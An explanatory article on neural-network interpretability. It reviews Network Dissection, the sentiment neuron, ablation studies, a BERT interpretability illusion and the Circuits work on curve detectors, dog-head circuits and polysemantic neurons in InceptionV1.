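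The cut-off is low, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each pass it if they share only 77 pixels. Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. A channel can also detect a concept well and still score low. Since the marked region covers about 0.5 per cent of positions, a channel can't score much above 0.05 for a concept that fills a tenth of all pixels, however well it tracks that concept. Using a later version of the method, Bau, Zhu and colleagues found a channel that scored only 0.09 for "airplane" (*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, 2020). Yet a simple threshold on its peak activation separated aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50.

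### Which layers and networks have nameable units

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues used a version of AlexNet (the 2012 ImageNet winner) that had been trained to recognise scenes. They showed online raters the 15 images that most strongly activated each channel, with the active patches highlighted. The raters judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks the results down by type of concept. The table's last two columns cover only the channels for which people had found a valid description.

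| Layer | Channels | People found a valid description | Of these, colours and textures | Of these, objects | Raters accepted the automatic label | Raters accepted the human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 22 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 109 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 127 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 114 | 71% | 91% |

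The automatic labels are worst in the first layer, where Broden has too few suitable words. If a channel responds to something Broden doesn't include, it gets a poor name or none. For instance, people said one fourth-layer channel detected windows, while the program labelled it "chequered".

The 2020 version used 1,825 concepts, a threshold of 1 per cent, and a deeper scene classifier, VGG-16. The 512 channels of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the channels matched 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours.

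The 2017 comparison counted how many distinct concepts had a detector in each network's last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on single objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen requires recognising the things in it. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received colour input. AlexNet had many fewer detectors when trained with batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training, even though its accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent.

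### Rotating the axes

Szegedy and others claimed in 2013 that high-level units were no more interpretable than random combinations of them. If so, any direction in a layer might match some concept as well as a single unit does. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the axes of a layer.

Imagine a layer with two units, *a* for dogs and *b* for wheels. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with two new quantities:

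r₁ = (a + b)/√2

r₂ = (b − a)/√2

Now r₁ responds to both dogs and wheels, while r₂ rises for wheels and falls for dogs, so neither has a simple name. But no information is lost, because (r₁ − r₂)/√2 equals *a*, and the next layer could produce exactly the same output as before if its weights were adjusted to match.

The researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer, and the number of distinct concepts that had a detector fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the layers above a rotated layer, and the network reached 51.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.9 per cent without the rotation.

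This is good evidence that training aligns concepts with single units much more often than chance would. One likely reason is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the unit axes different from all other directions. But random directions are a weak comparison. A direction chosen for a concept, by combining several units that each partly respond to it, might match the concept better than any single unit does, and the experiment didn't look for such directions. Bau and colleagues noted that concepts often align with combinations of units.

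### The sentiment neuron

The best-known nameable unit in a language model came from a network trained only to predict text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, which processes text in order and updates a list of numbers as it goes. The network was a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units. It learned to predict each next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes in total, without any labels for whether a review was favourable.

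The researchers then trained a linear classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using the values of the model's 4,096 units at the end of each review. They noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units and relied mostly on one, according to OpenAI's post about the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*. On film reviews from IMDB, the distribution of this unit's final values had two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment.

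If the other 4,095 units add little to the sentiment unit, they may contain no information about sentiment, or they may contain the same information as that unit. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, distinguished between these possibilities by training classifiers without the sentiment unit.

| Units given to the classifier | SST (short film reviews) | MR (short film reviews) | CR (product reviews) | IMDB (full film reviews) |
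|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Accuracy hardly changed without the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random groups of 100 units, and most beat the sentiment unit on SST. The sentiment information was clearly spread across many units. But it takes about a hundred ordinary units to match this one, and their retrained copy of the model also developed a sentiment unit, with the sign reversed. The unit is therefore real, but the claim that it holds nearly all the information is wrong.

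They also found that adding "Terrible" to the end of every SST review cut the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76 to 72.16 per cent, and adding "Wonderful" cut it to 52.17 per cent, because the final state depends too much on the last words. Averaging the state over the whole review removed the problem but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy on short texts.

Deleting a unit from the classifier's input doesn't change the language model, so these tests can't show whether the model uses the unit when it generates text. Radford and colleagues had tested this directly by holding the unit at 1 or −1 while the model generated reviews. The reviews were mostly favourable at 1 and mostly unfavourable at −1, although some of the negative ones contained positive sentences.

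### Does the network need its nameable units?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, doubted that easily described units deserve so much attention. They measured how strongly a unit prefers one class:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation over all the other classes. A unit that averages 4 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. The researchers then set units to zero and checked whether removing the selective ones hurt the network's performance more than removing the others.

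Morcos and colleagues found that removing more selective units did not generally do more damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In an ImageNet network, selective channels mattered no more than others. They also trained 200 networks on the same CIFAR-10 images. The five that did best on new images coped better with the loss of units than the five that did worst, so good networks seemed to rely less on any single unit. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or synthesising images for them, "may be misleading".

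Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations and also found that overall accuracy barely changed, but they then looked at each class separately. They removed one channel, which responded to beds, from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so Morcos's measure could hardly have detected it. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a more selective channel tended to cause a larger drop in the class it affected most.

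When a unit is erased, the worst-hit of 365 classes will look bad partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by also erasing random directions, which did less damage to the worst-hit class than erasing real units. Bau and colleagues (2020) guarded against chance more directly by ranking channels on training images and measuring the damage on new ones. Their main example is the class "ski resort" in VGG-16. The four channels whose individual removal hurt the class most were labelled snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing all four cut accuracy from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. The table gives the results for larger groups of the layer's 512 channels.

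| Channels removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance: 50%) | All 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results were similar for other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important channels left accuracy at 53.0 per cent on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by just 3.6 points.

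The two sides were measuring different things, overall accuracy and accuracy on individual classes. Overall accuracy matters to an engineer who wants to shrink a network, but a researcher who wants to explain why a network labels a photograph a bedroom needs the results for each class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) supports this reading. It found that some units mattered to most classes, some to a few and some to none. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) still held that interpretable units are not critical to generalisation, which can be true even if each is critical to a few classes.

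Class selectivity is also a poor measure of whether a unit represents a nameable concept. A unit that detects fur could respond to dozens of dog breeds and so score low on Morcos's index. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features, and Bau's later study found that the channels that best matched a concept were the ones important to many classes.

The ski-resort test, however, chose channels by their importance and looked at the names afterwards. A fairer test of a name is to choose units by name and see what changes. Bau and colleagues did this in a network that generates pictures of churches. When they switched off the 20 units that best matched "tree", the pictures lost 53.3 per cent of their tree pixels, while the buildings stayed and gained plausible walls where trees had hidden them. Forcing on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but almost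 never to the sky. This is the best evidence here that such labels can describe what units do, although the effect requires a group of units and nearly half of the tree pixels remained.

### One BERT neuron on three datasets

A label can also fit a neuron on one dataset and fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, while those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set alone would have suggested a clear label for the neuron.

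Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had picked them. Both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for single neurons, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, and 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region for each dataset. Similar sentences lie close together within each region, so the ten furthest along a direction tend to resemble one another whatever the direction means. People also find patterns too readily.

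This is compatible with the rotation experiment, in which random directions did far worse than units, because the two studies used different tests and different kinds of units. A direction can easily seem to match a concept in its ten top examples, whereas the overlap score counts every labelled image. Zhou and colleagues had noticed this in 2017, when a random combination of AlexNet channels seemed to pick out heads consistently in its top images but scored lower over the whole dataset. Bolukbasi's "neurons" are the 768 numbers in BERT's final output vector, and no ReLU acts on these separately, so there is less reason to expect concepts to line up with them.

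Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets. For 915 common tokens, the researchers checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-token pairs within a single dataset, compared with 1.7 per cent by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs passed in all four datasets, which is still far more than expected by chance. The researchers advise testing any label on several datasets.

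### Automatic labels since 2020

Labelling pixels by hand is slow, so later methods used other models for more of the work. Bau's 2020 version replaced Broden's human labels with a segmentation network, which outlines objects automatically. The network's outlines overlapped with human ones by only 23.4 per cent on average for objects, and its mistakes affect the labels given to units. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each neuron in a smaller language model, based on text that activated it. They scored each description by using it to predict the neuron's activations on other text.

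By 2025, researchers had also changed what they labelled. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes one framework for judging such descriptions and defines a unit as any single number computed from the input. This covers neurons, channels, directions chosen to match a concept, and the features of sparse autoencoders. Researchers using this definition no longer need to assume that single neurons represent concepts, an assumption that the rotation test supported for AlexNet and Bolukbasi's results undermined for BERT. They need reliable scores because there are far more directions than neurons, and a random direction can look meaningful when judged by the ten inputs that activate it most.

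## Curve detectors in InceptionV1: from what neurons respond to, to how they are built

Network Dissection matches one unit in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, most closely with cats. Researchers at OpenAI who studied it further think it responds to whiskers that point left. They spent as long as they needed on a few units, without using a fixed list of concepts, and then read the weights to find out how the network builds those units.

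They published the results as the Circuits thread, a series of short articles that ran in Distill from March 2020 into 2021. They wanted to understand one network by studying each neuron and its connections. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a group to attempt this. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a conference talk, Olah (2020) estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of them quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers.

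### Three claims

*Zoom In*, the opening essay of the thread, makes three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, which are often single neurons, and researchers can study them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can study these rigorously too.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. The essay calls this universality.

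Olah and colleagues describe their claims as deliberately speculative. They had in mind Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, two of which are still part of biology, while the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. The universality claim had only anecdotal support in 2020. Circuit research could continue without it, but would have nothing to study if their other two claims were false.

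Many researchers doubted the first claim. Nearly everyone agreed that units in the first layer of an image network detect edges, but far fewer believed in units for ears, cars or faces. Curve detectors fall between these cases, so they made a good test. Curves are also easy to draw, which allows controlled experiments, and the units are close enough to the input that a person can follow every connection back to the pixels. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a later article in the thread, points out that biologists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals. The team expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months.

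### Ten units and seven arguments

The curve detectors in mixed3b are ten units that each respond to curves in a different orientation. One might respond to an arch, and another to the same arch lying on its side. They detect curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and respond more strongly when the two sides of the curve have different colours. Short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, also excite them slightly. The researchers have several explanations for this but don't favour any of them.

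The researchers distinguish four claims that "this unit detects curves" can imply. *Causality* means that the curve itself excites the unit, rather than something that tends to appear with curves. *Generality* means that the unit responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. *Purity* means that the unit detects only curves. The *family* claim is that the ten units together cover every orientation. The researchers offer seven arguments, each of which supports some of these claims better than others.

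| Argument | What the researchers did | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Synthesised images that excite each unit | Causality |
| Dataset examples | Examined real images at every level of activation | Purity |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves of known orientation and radius | Causality and generality |
| Joint tuning | Rotated real images and recorded all the units | Family |
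| Implementation | Read the weights coming into the units | Causality and purity |
| Use | Read the weights going out to the next layer | That later units treat these as curve detectors |
| Hand-written circuit | Set weights by hand and compared the behaviour | That the explanation of the weights is enough to detect curves |

None of these methods is specific to curves, and neuroscientists used several of them on animals first.

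Feature visualisation is the quickest method. Gradient ascent on any of the ten units produces an image of a curve, even when the researchers add a diversity term to make several images differ from one another. If a unit had two equally strong triggers, this test would probably have revealed the second. A weaker trigger could easily stay hidden, because gradient ascent searches for the highest activations. Geirhos and colleagues later showed that a synthetic image can even be unrelated to how a unit behaves on photographs. The case that these units are pure curve detectors therefore depends on how they respond to real images.

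### Unit 379 on real images

The researchers did most of this work on one of the ten, unit 379 of mixed3b (3b:379). They ran it on ImageNet and recorded the weighted sum before the ReLU, since negative sums show how far the unit is from firing. The average sum is about −200. The unit fires, meaning that the sum is above zero, in 11 per cent of cases, and the frequency of activations falls exponentially with their strength.

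They then drew random images from every part of this range. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the synthetic image. Weak activations came from flawed curves, such as ones too flat or at a slightly wrong angle. Sums near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. Sampling the whole range protects against a mistake Bolukbasi and colleagues identified in interpreting BERT, where the ten strongest examples suggested a meaning that did not fit other examples.

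Many of the images that activated unit 3b:379 most strongly were photographs of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To find out which part of each photograph was responsible, the researchers calculated how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. They could do this exactly because each earlier unit adds its activation times its weight to the sum before the ReLU. They then synthesised an image for the whole list of contributions, which showed what the most influential earlier units were responding to. In the photographs that strongly activated 3b:379, those units were responding to the curves.

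One member of the team also labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations. The team drew a fixed number of images from each band of activation to get enough strong examples. An image counted as a curve if it had a curve at about the preferred orientation that crossed most of its width. It was an imperfect curve if the curve was too flat, slightly off-angle or broken by a corner, and an opposing curve if the curve was more than 45 degrees off. All other images were labelled unrelated. The four groups separated cleanly by activation.

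Still, many images that activated the unit had the label "unrelated". When the team synthesised images of what contributed to the unit's activation in these cases, many showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. The labeller had also been looking at curves for so long that afterimages made subtle ones hard to judge. The researchers suggest that the unit detects curves better than a person in these cases.

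That may be true, but if every disagreement between the unit and the labeller counts as the labeller's mistake, the labels can never be evidence against the hypothesis. The images of the contributions aren't an independent check either. Many of the earlier units are curve and line detectors, so their synthetic images will look like curves and lines. A second person who labelled the disputed photographs after a rest would have been a better judge.

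Using a fixed number of images per band hides how rare strong activations are. They are many orders of magnitude rarer than weak ones, so if every firing counts equally, weak and ambiguous cases far outnumber the clear ones. Even among images labelled as curves, the unit fired weakly or not at all on most, though labelling errors account for part of this. The researchers preferred to weight each case by its activation, since a strong activation has more influence on the next layer. With this weighting, if a unit outputs 10 on nine images and 900 on a tenth, the tenth provides 900 of the total 990, or 91 per cent.

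On this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55 per cent of the output of 3b:379. The researchers consider this consistent with a curve detector and attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. This is the weakest number in their case, because a second trigger that is uncommon or excites the unit only moderately could account for some of the other 45 per cent. Olah and colleagues claim only that any other stimuli must be rare or cause weaker activations, which the data support better than the claim that the unit responds only to curves.

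### Drawn curves, and how easily the response breaks

Photographs aren't labeled with the radius and orientation of the curves in them, so the team drew curves and varied both. Some of these drawings excited the units up to 24 standard deviations above the average for ImageNet. The drawings that excited the units most resembled the synthetic images in orientation and curvature.

The responses to drawn curves are the most direct evidence for causality, because a curve on a plain background contains no clock face or wheel. They are also the best evidence for generality, because the units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and changes in colour or brightness made little difference. Tighter curves excited a unit over a wider range of rotations, as expected from the geometry, since a full circle contains arcs in every orientation and a straight line contains none.

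The units also respond a little to straight edges at certain angles, so they might have been responding to any shape with roughly the right orientation. The researchers tested this with drawings of two straight lines that meet at a point. A unit responded when either line ran along the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did, which is when the drawing looks most like the curve. The response grew as the researchers gradually rounded the corner into an arc, which shows that the units respond strongly to a whole curve and weakly to pieces of it.

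But the same drawings showed that the units are fragile. Plots of activation against radius and orientation have thin streaks instead of the smooth patch that a reliable detector would give. In these streaks, a change that a person can barely see shifts the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers found the same weakness as early as the second layer. Because they had varied only radius and orientation, they expected worse failures among all the possible changes to an image's pixels. The units respond to many kinds of curve, but a particular curve may not get the expected response even if a very similar one did.

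### Gaps in the family

The researchers tested whether the ten units are rotated versions of one another by rotating photographs that excited one of them. As that unit's activation fell, the next unit's rose. Each unit's activation rose and fell once as the photographs rotated, peaking around the unit's preferred orientation.

*Zoom In* slightly overstates the units' coverage when it says that together they span the full range of orientations. The more detailed plots show two large gaps on one side of the circle and smaller ones on the other. The team attributed these gaps to the layer's "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations and help fill them.

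In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the layer's activations to look for directions that combine several units. Some of the directions matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves in orientations that no single unit covered. One double curve unit broke down into three features: two curve detectors and a leftover double curve. When Gorton penalised activity more heavily, which forces the autoencoder to use fewer features at a time, the leftover feature shrank and the two plain curve detectors grew.

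Gorton calls this a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic survey. The examples still fit the first claim of *Zoom In* fairly well, because that claim was about directions. They also mean that a study of the ten most obvious units missed part of the family.

### Reading the weights

So far, all the evidence concerns how the units respond. The other three arguments concern how the network produces that response.

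Researchers often publish pictures of first-layer weights, which connect directly to pixels, but according to *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), they had hardly ever looked at the weights between hidden layers. For curves, the team could interpret a weight because they already knew what the units at both ends respond to. Mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b, has smaller and less selective curve detectors, which are among the main inputs to the ten in mixed3b.

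Because the network is convolutional, a later unit takes input from an earlier one at several positions. For the curve detectors it is a grid of 5 by 5 positions, each with its own weight, so 25 weights connect any pair of units. Suppose the later unit responds to large arches and the earlier one to small arches. The real weights follow a pattern like this one, which uses invented numbers:

```
  0  -1  -1  -1   0
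  0   2   2   2   0
  2  -1  -1  -1   2
  0   0   0   0   0
  0   0   0   0   0
```

The positive weights form an arch. When the image contains a large arch, the small-arch detector fires at the five positions along it. If its activation is 1 at each, it adds 5 × 2 = 10 to the later unit's sum. On a wallpaper covered in small arches, the small-arch detector fires at all 25 positions, but the negative weights reduce the total to 10 − 6 = 4. The later unit therefore responds more strongly to one clear curve than to a repeating texture.

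Olah and colleagues call this a search for tangent curves. At each point along the large curve, the later unit takes positive input from earlier detectors whose curves run along it there. An earlier detector tilted slightly to the left often has larger weights on the left side of the arch, where the arch tilts the same way. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation, here cup shapes, have negative weights at every point along the arch. With weights of −2 and an activation of 1 at the same five positions, they would subtract 10 and cancel the excitation.

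This is a simplification, because InceptionV1 reduces the number of channels from mixed3a and applies a ReLU before the 5 by 5 grid. The researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU between them, which usually makes the pattern easier to see but can occasionally hide something.

The same method works further back, and the whole chain is five layers long:

| Layer | Units that lead to curve detectors |
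|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular angle and position |
| conv2d1 | Complex Gabor units, which respond to an edge at a particular angle, wherever exactly it is and whichever side is darker |
| conv2d2 | Line detectors (about a quarter of the layer) and tiny curve detectors |
| mixed3a | Early curve detectors, which also respond weakly to the opposite orientation |
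| mixed3b | The ten curve detectors, without that second response |

Gabor filters usually come in pairs, one for a dark-to-light edge and one for a light-to-dark edge. Complex Gabor units get their tolerance by taking positive input from both. In the later steps, each family of units mostly has positive weights along the tangents of the shape it helps to build. The negative weights for opposite orientations probably also explain the last change in the table, because they would suppress the images that trigger the early detectors' unwanted second response.

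Reading a neuron's incoming weights strengthens the case for causality more than testing it on another thousand photographs would, because the weights reveal a mechanism that would respond to curves whether or not the photographs contained misleading coincidences. The weights are less conclusive about purity, or whether the neuron responds only to curves. The researchers saw no sign of a second mechanism, but each neuron has many small weights that they could not explain. Voss and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of the neuron's behaviour these account for. A hundred small weights that all favour the same texture might together have as much effect as one large weight.

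The sixth argument is based on how the next layer uses the ten units. They feed units that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. A circle detector, for example, takes positive input from each curve detector at the position where that arc of the circle would be. Another type of unit has the opposite arrangement and responds to curves that face away from the centre. One unit in the next layer seemed to prefer a confusing mixture of angles until the researchers looked at photographs and found that it was responding to the rims of cups and pans seen from above. If a curve detector also responded to something else that was common, it would pass that signal on to all of these later units, so their sensible behaviour is mild evidence for purity.

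### Ten copies of one circuit

Each pair of units has its own grid of 25 weights. One grid is easy to read, but the curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, too many to inspect individually. The task is manageable only because the network has learned the same patterns at different angles.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this repetition with a term from group theory. A function f is equivariant if a change to its input has the same effect as a corresponding change to its output:

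$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

Here x is the image, f(x) is the list of the ten curve detectors' activations at one position, and g is a 36-degree rotation. Applying g to the image should move each activation one place along the list. The units aren't spaced perfectly evenly, so this is only approximately true.

The weights have a matching symmetry. If T turns a unit into its rotated counterpart, then

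$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

This means that only the angle between two units matters, as long as the grid of weights rotates with them. In a clean example with four detectors spaced 90 degrees apart, each later unit gets positive input from the early unit with the same orientation and negative input from the opposite one, and the arc of weights rotates to match the unit's orientation.

Two families of ten evenly spaced units would have 100 grids between them. With perfect symmetry, a person would need to understand only ten, one for each possible angle between an early unit and a later one. The reduction is greater for larger families. One estimate is that symmetry reduces the amount to understand in the whole curve circuit by a factor of about 50.

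Other features form such families too. Line and edge detectors come in rotated versions, some colour units come in different hues, and many units in the middle layers come in mirrored pairs. A slightly more complicated symmetry explains how the network can use colour while ignoring which colours are present. Units that respond to a change of colour from top to bottom excite a horizontal line detector, whatever the hue, and units that respond to a change from left to right inhibit it. Any contrast across the line therefore excites the detector, whether it is green against purple or blue against yellow.

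Researchers who expect symmetry may see more of it than there is, so Olah and colleagues tested a prediction. If the families in the original network were real, a network built to have rotated copies should contain similar features. They trained one, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which half the units automatically had 16 rotated copies and the other half had to respond the same way at any rotation. As predicted, it had curve detectors at mixed3b, as well as units for fur that parts in a certain direction and for object boundaries. The network classified images very poorly because nobody had tuned it. Nothing in its design required the copied features to be curves, although the design did guarantee that there would be rotated copies.

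Symmetry has limits as a shortcut. Researchers first have to find the families, which takes a lot of work. Some families, including the curve detectors, have missing members. And one unit may have slightly different connections from the rest, so someone who studied only the others would miss the difference.

### Writing the weights by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers tested their understanding of the curve circuit by building one themselves. One member of the team set the weights without consulting those of InceptionV1, using only the general account that edges combine into lines, lines into early curves, and early curves into curves, with positive weights along the tangents and rotated copies throughout. A small Python program filled in the numbers. Olah explained in his talk that the resulting circuit covered hundreds of neurons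 over five layers.

The team then showed both networks the same drawn curves. Across a range of radii and orientations, the artificial curve detectors gave approximately the same responses as the natural ones. They handled variations in colour and texture less well. This roughly fits the account of the colour units above. The original network feeds colour and texture information into its shape detectors at several stages, and a program limited to edges, lines and curves has no substitute for that information.

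The experiment is a demanding test in one way, because it is much harder to write down tens of thousands of weights that work than to explain existing weights plausibly. A serious mistake in the account, such as the wrong sign for opposite orientations, would probably have prevented the weights from detecting curves properly.

A working copy proves that this method is sufficient to detect drawn curves, but a different set of weights could perhaps give much the same responses. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this particular method comes from reading its weights. The copy also provides little evidence about purity. It was written without a second function, so it would match a pure curve detector and an impure one equally well on drawings of curves. The copy falls short on colour and texture, so it explains only part of the detectors' generality, which was one of the four original claims.

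People could also explain 95 per cent of a network's weights and overlook something important in the remaining 5 per cent. One way to measure this is to rebuild the network from only the part they understand. If the rebuilt version performs much worse than the original on ordinary photographs, the missing weights were important. Matching a few units on drawings is a first step, but replacing the original units inside the classifier and checking its accuracy is a stricter test.

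### A longer circuit: dog heads that face left and right

Curves are simple, but doubts about meaningful units were mostly about units for complicated features, so *Zoom In* also describes a circuit that spans four layers and recognises dog heads. More than a hundred ImageNet categories are dog breeds, so it isn't surprising that InceptionV1 has many units for parts of dogs.

Researchers must first establish that such a unit responds to heads at all. Olah discusses a unit whose dataset examples all show dogs' heads. It might respond only to snouts, or to a kind of fur found only on the head. But its synthetic image contains eyes, a snout and fur in roughly their proper arrangement, which makes both alternatives less likely.

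InceptionV1 recognises heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. This is more elaborate than recognising a head from any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, which a network could also do. The pathways run for three layers and inhibit each other at each step. Units in the last layer of the circuit then take positive input from both and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". It resembles the way complex Gabor units combine dark-to-light and light-to-dark edges.

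Let l and r stand for the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. A much simplified version of the circuit is

$$L=\max(0,\,l-r),\qquad R=\max(0,\,r-l),\qquad D=L+R$$

If the evidence for a left-facing head is clear, say l = 3 and r = 0, then L is 3, R is 0 and the final unit D is 3. D is also 3 for a right-facing head, with l = 0 and r = 3. If the evidence is equally strong for both, with l = 3 and r = 3, the two cancel and D is 0. So D responds to either orientation alone but not to both at once, which is an exclusive or.

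The spatial weights fit this description. Some units in the pathways respond to a head together with a neck, and they take positive input from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. In the final step, the regions of positive weight for the two directions extend from the centre to opposite sides, so that a snout ends up at the same point whichever way the dog faces. (The circuit isn't completely separate from the rest of the network. Some units for parts of heads also influence the later head detectors directly.)

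The simplified circuit also shows why it can be risky to multiply weights together and ignore the ReLU between them. The path from l to D through L has weights 1 and 1, and the path through R has weights −1 and 1. With the ReLUs, l = 3 on its own raises D to 3. Without them, the combined weight is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, as if l had no effect on D. Voss and colleagues found the same problem in the boundary detectors of mixed3b, which respond to a change from fine texture to smooth surface in either direction. Fine texture strongly excites these units in some places and inhibits them in others, but it seemed to have no influence on them when the researchers multiplied the weights over two layers.

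The evidence for the dog-head circuit also includes an intervention. Olah reported that when the team removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right, as the two-pathway account predicts. This result connects the circuit to the network's final answer, which none of the seven arguments about curves does directly. It doesn't confirm every part of the account, such as the mutual inhibition. To test that, a researcher could set only the negative weights between the pathways to zero and check whether the final units then respond to evidence for both directions at once. *Zoom In* promised a later article that would test the circuit by editing its weights, but none of the nine articles that Distill lists for the thread is about dog heads.

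## Neurons with several meanings, and how far vision circuits could be taken

Researchers could read the curve and dog-head circuits because most of the units in them seem to respond to one kind of thing. Other units in InceptionV1 are harder to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues call these polysemantic neurons. Unit 55 of a later layer, mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they looked at synthesised images for the unit, they saw the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no common element linking the three.

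Neurons with several meanings make weights ambiguous. Suppose a unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts has a weight of 2 to a later unit that responds to whole cats and street scenes. That weight covers four links. The links from cat face to cat and from car front to street make sense, but those from cat face to street and from car front to cat look like mistakes, which other connections may or may not cancel. If each unit has five meanings, the weight covers 25 links, and a path through three such units covers 125 combinations of meanings. Nobody can interpret such a weight without knowing what many other units are doing at the same time.

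A unit with several triggers isn't always polysemantic. The last unit in the dog-head circuit responds to heads facing left and heads facing right, but both are dog heads. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on a person's judgement of which triggers are related.

### Storing cars in dog neurons

One circuit in InceptionV1 suggests how polysemantic neurons arise. A unit in the layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, although it could have had a car detector too. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They point out that the network had already separated cars from everything else before mixing them with dogs, so the mixing can't be due to difficulty in telling the two apart.

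Their explanation is that superposition saves neurons. A toy layer with four units shows how this could work. Give each feature its own pair of units, so that a dog sets units 1 and 2 to 1, a car sets units 3 and 4 to 1, and a clock sets units 1 and 3 to 1. Four units have six possible pairs, so the layer can store six features, and each unit takes part in three of them. A unit in the next layer can recover the feature stored in units *i* and *j* with

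$$\max(0,\;a_i+a_j-1)$$

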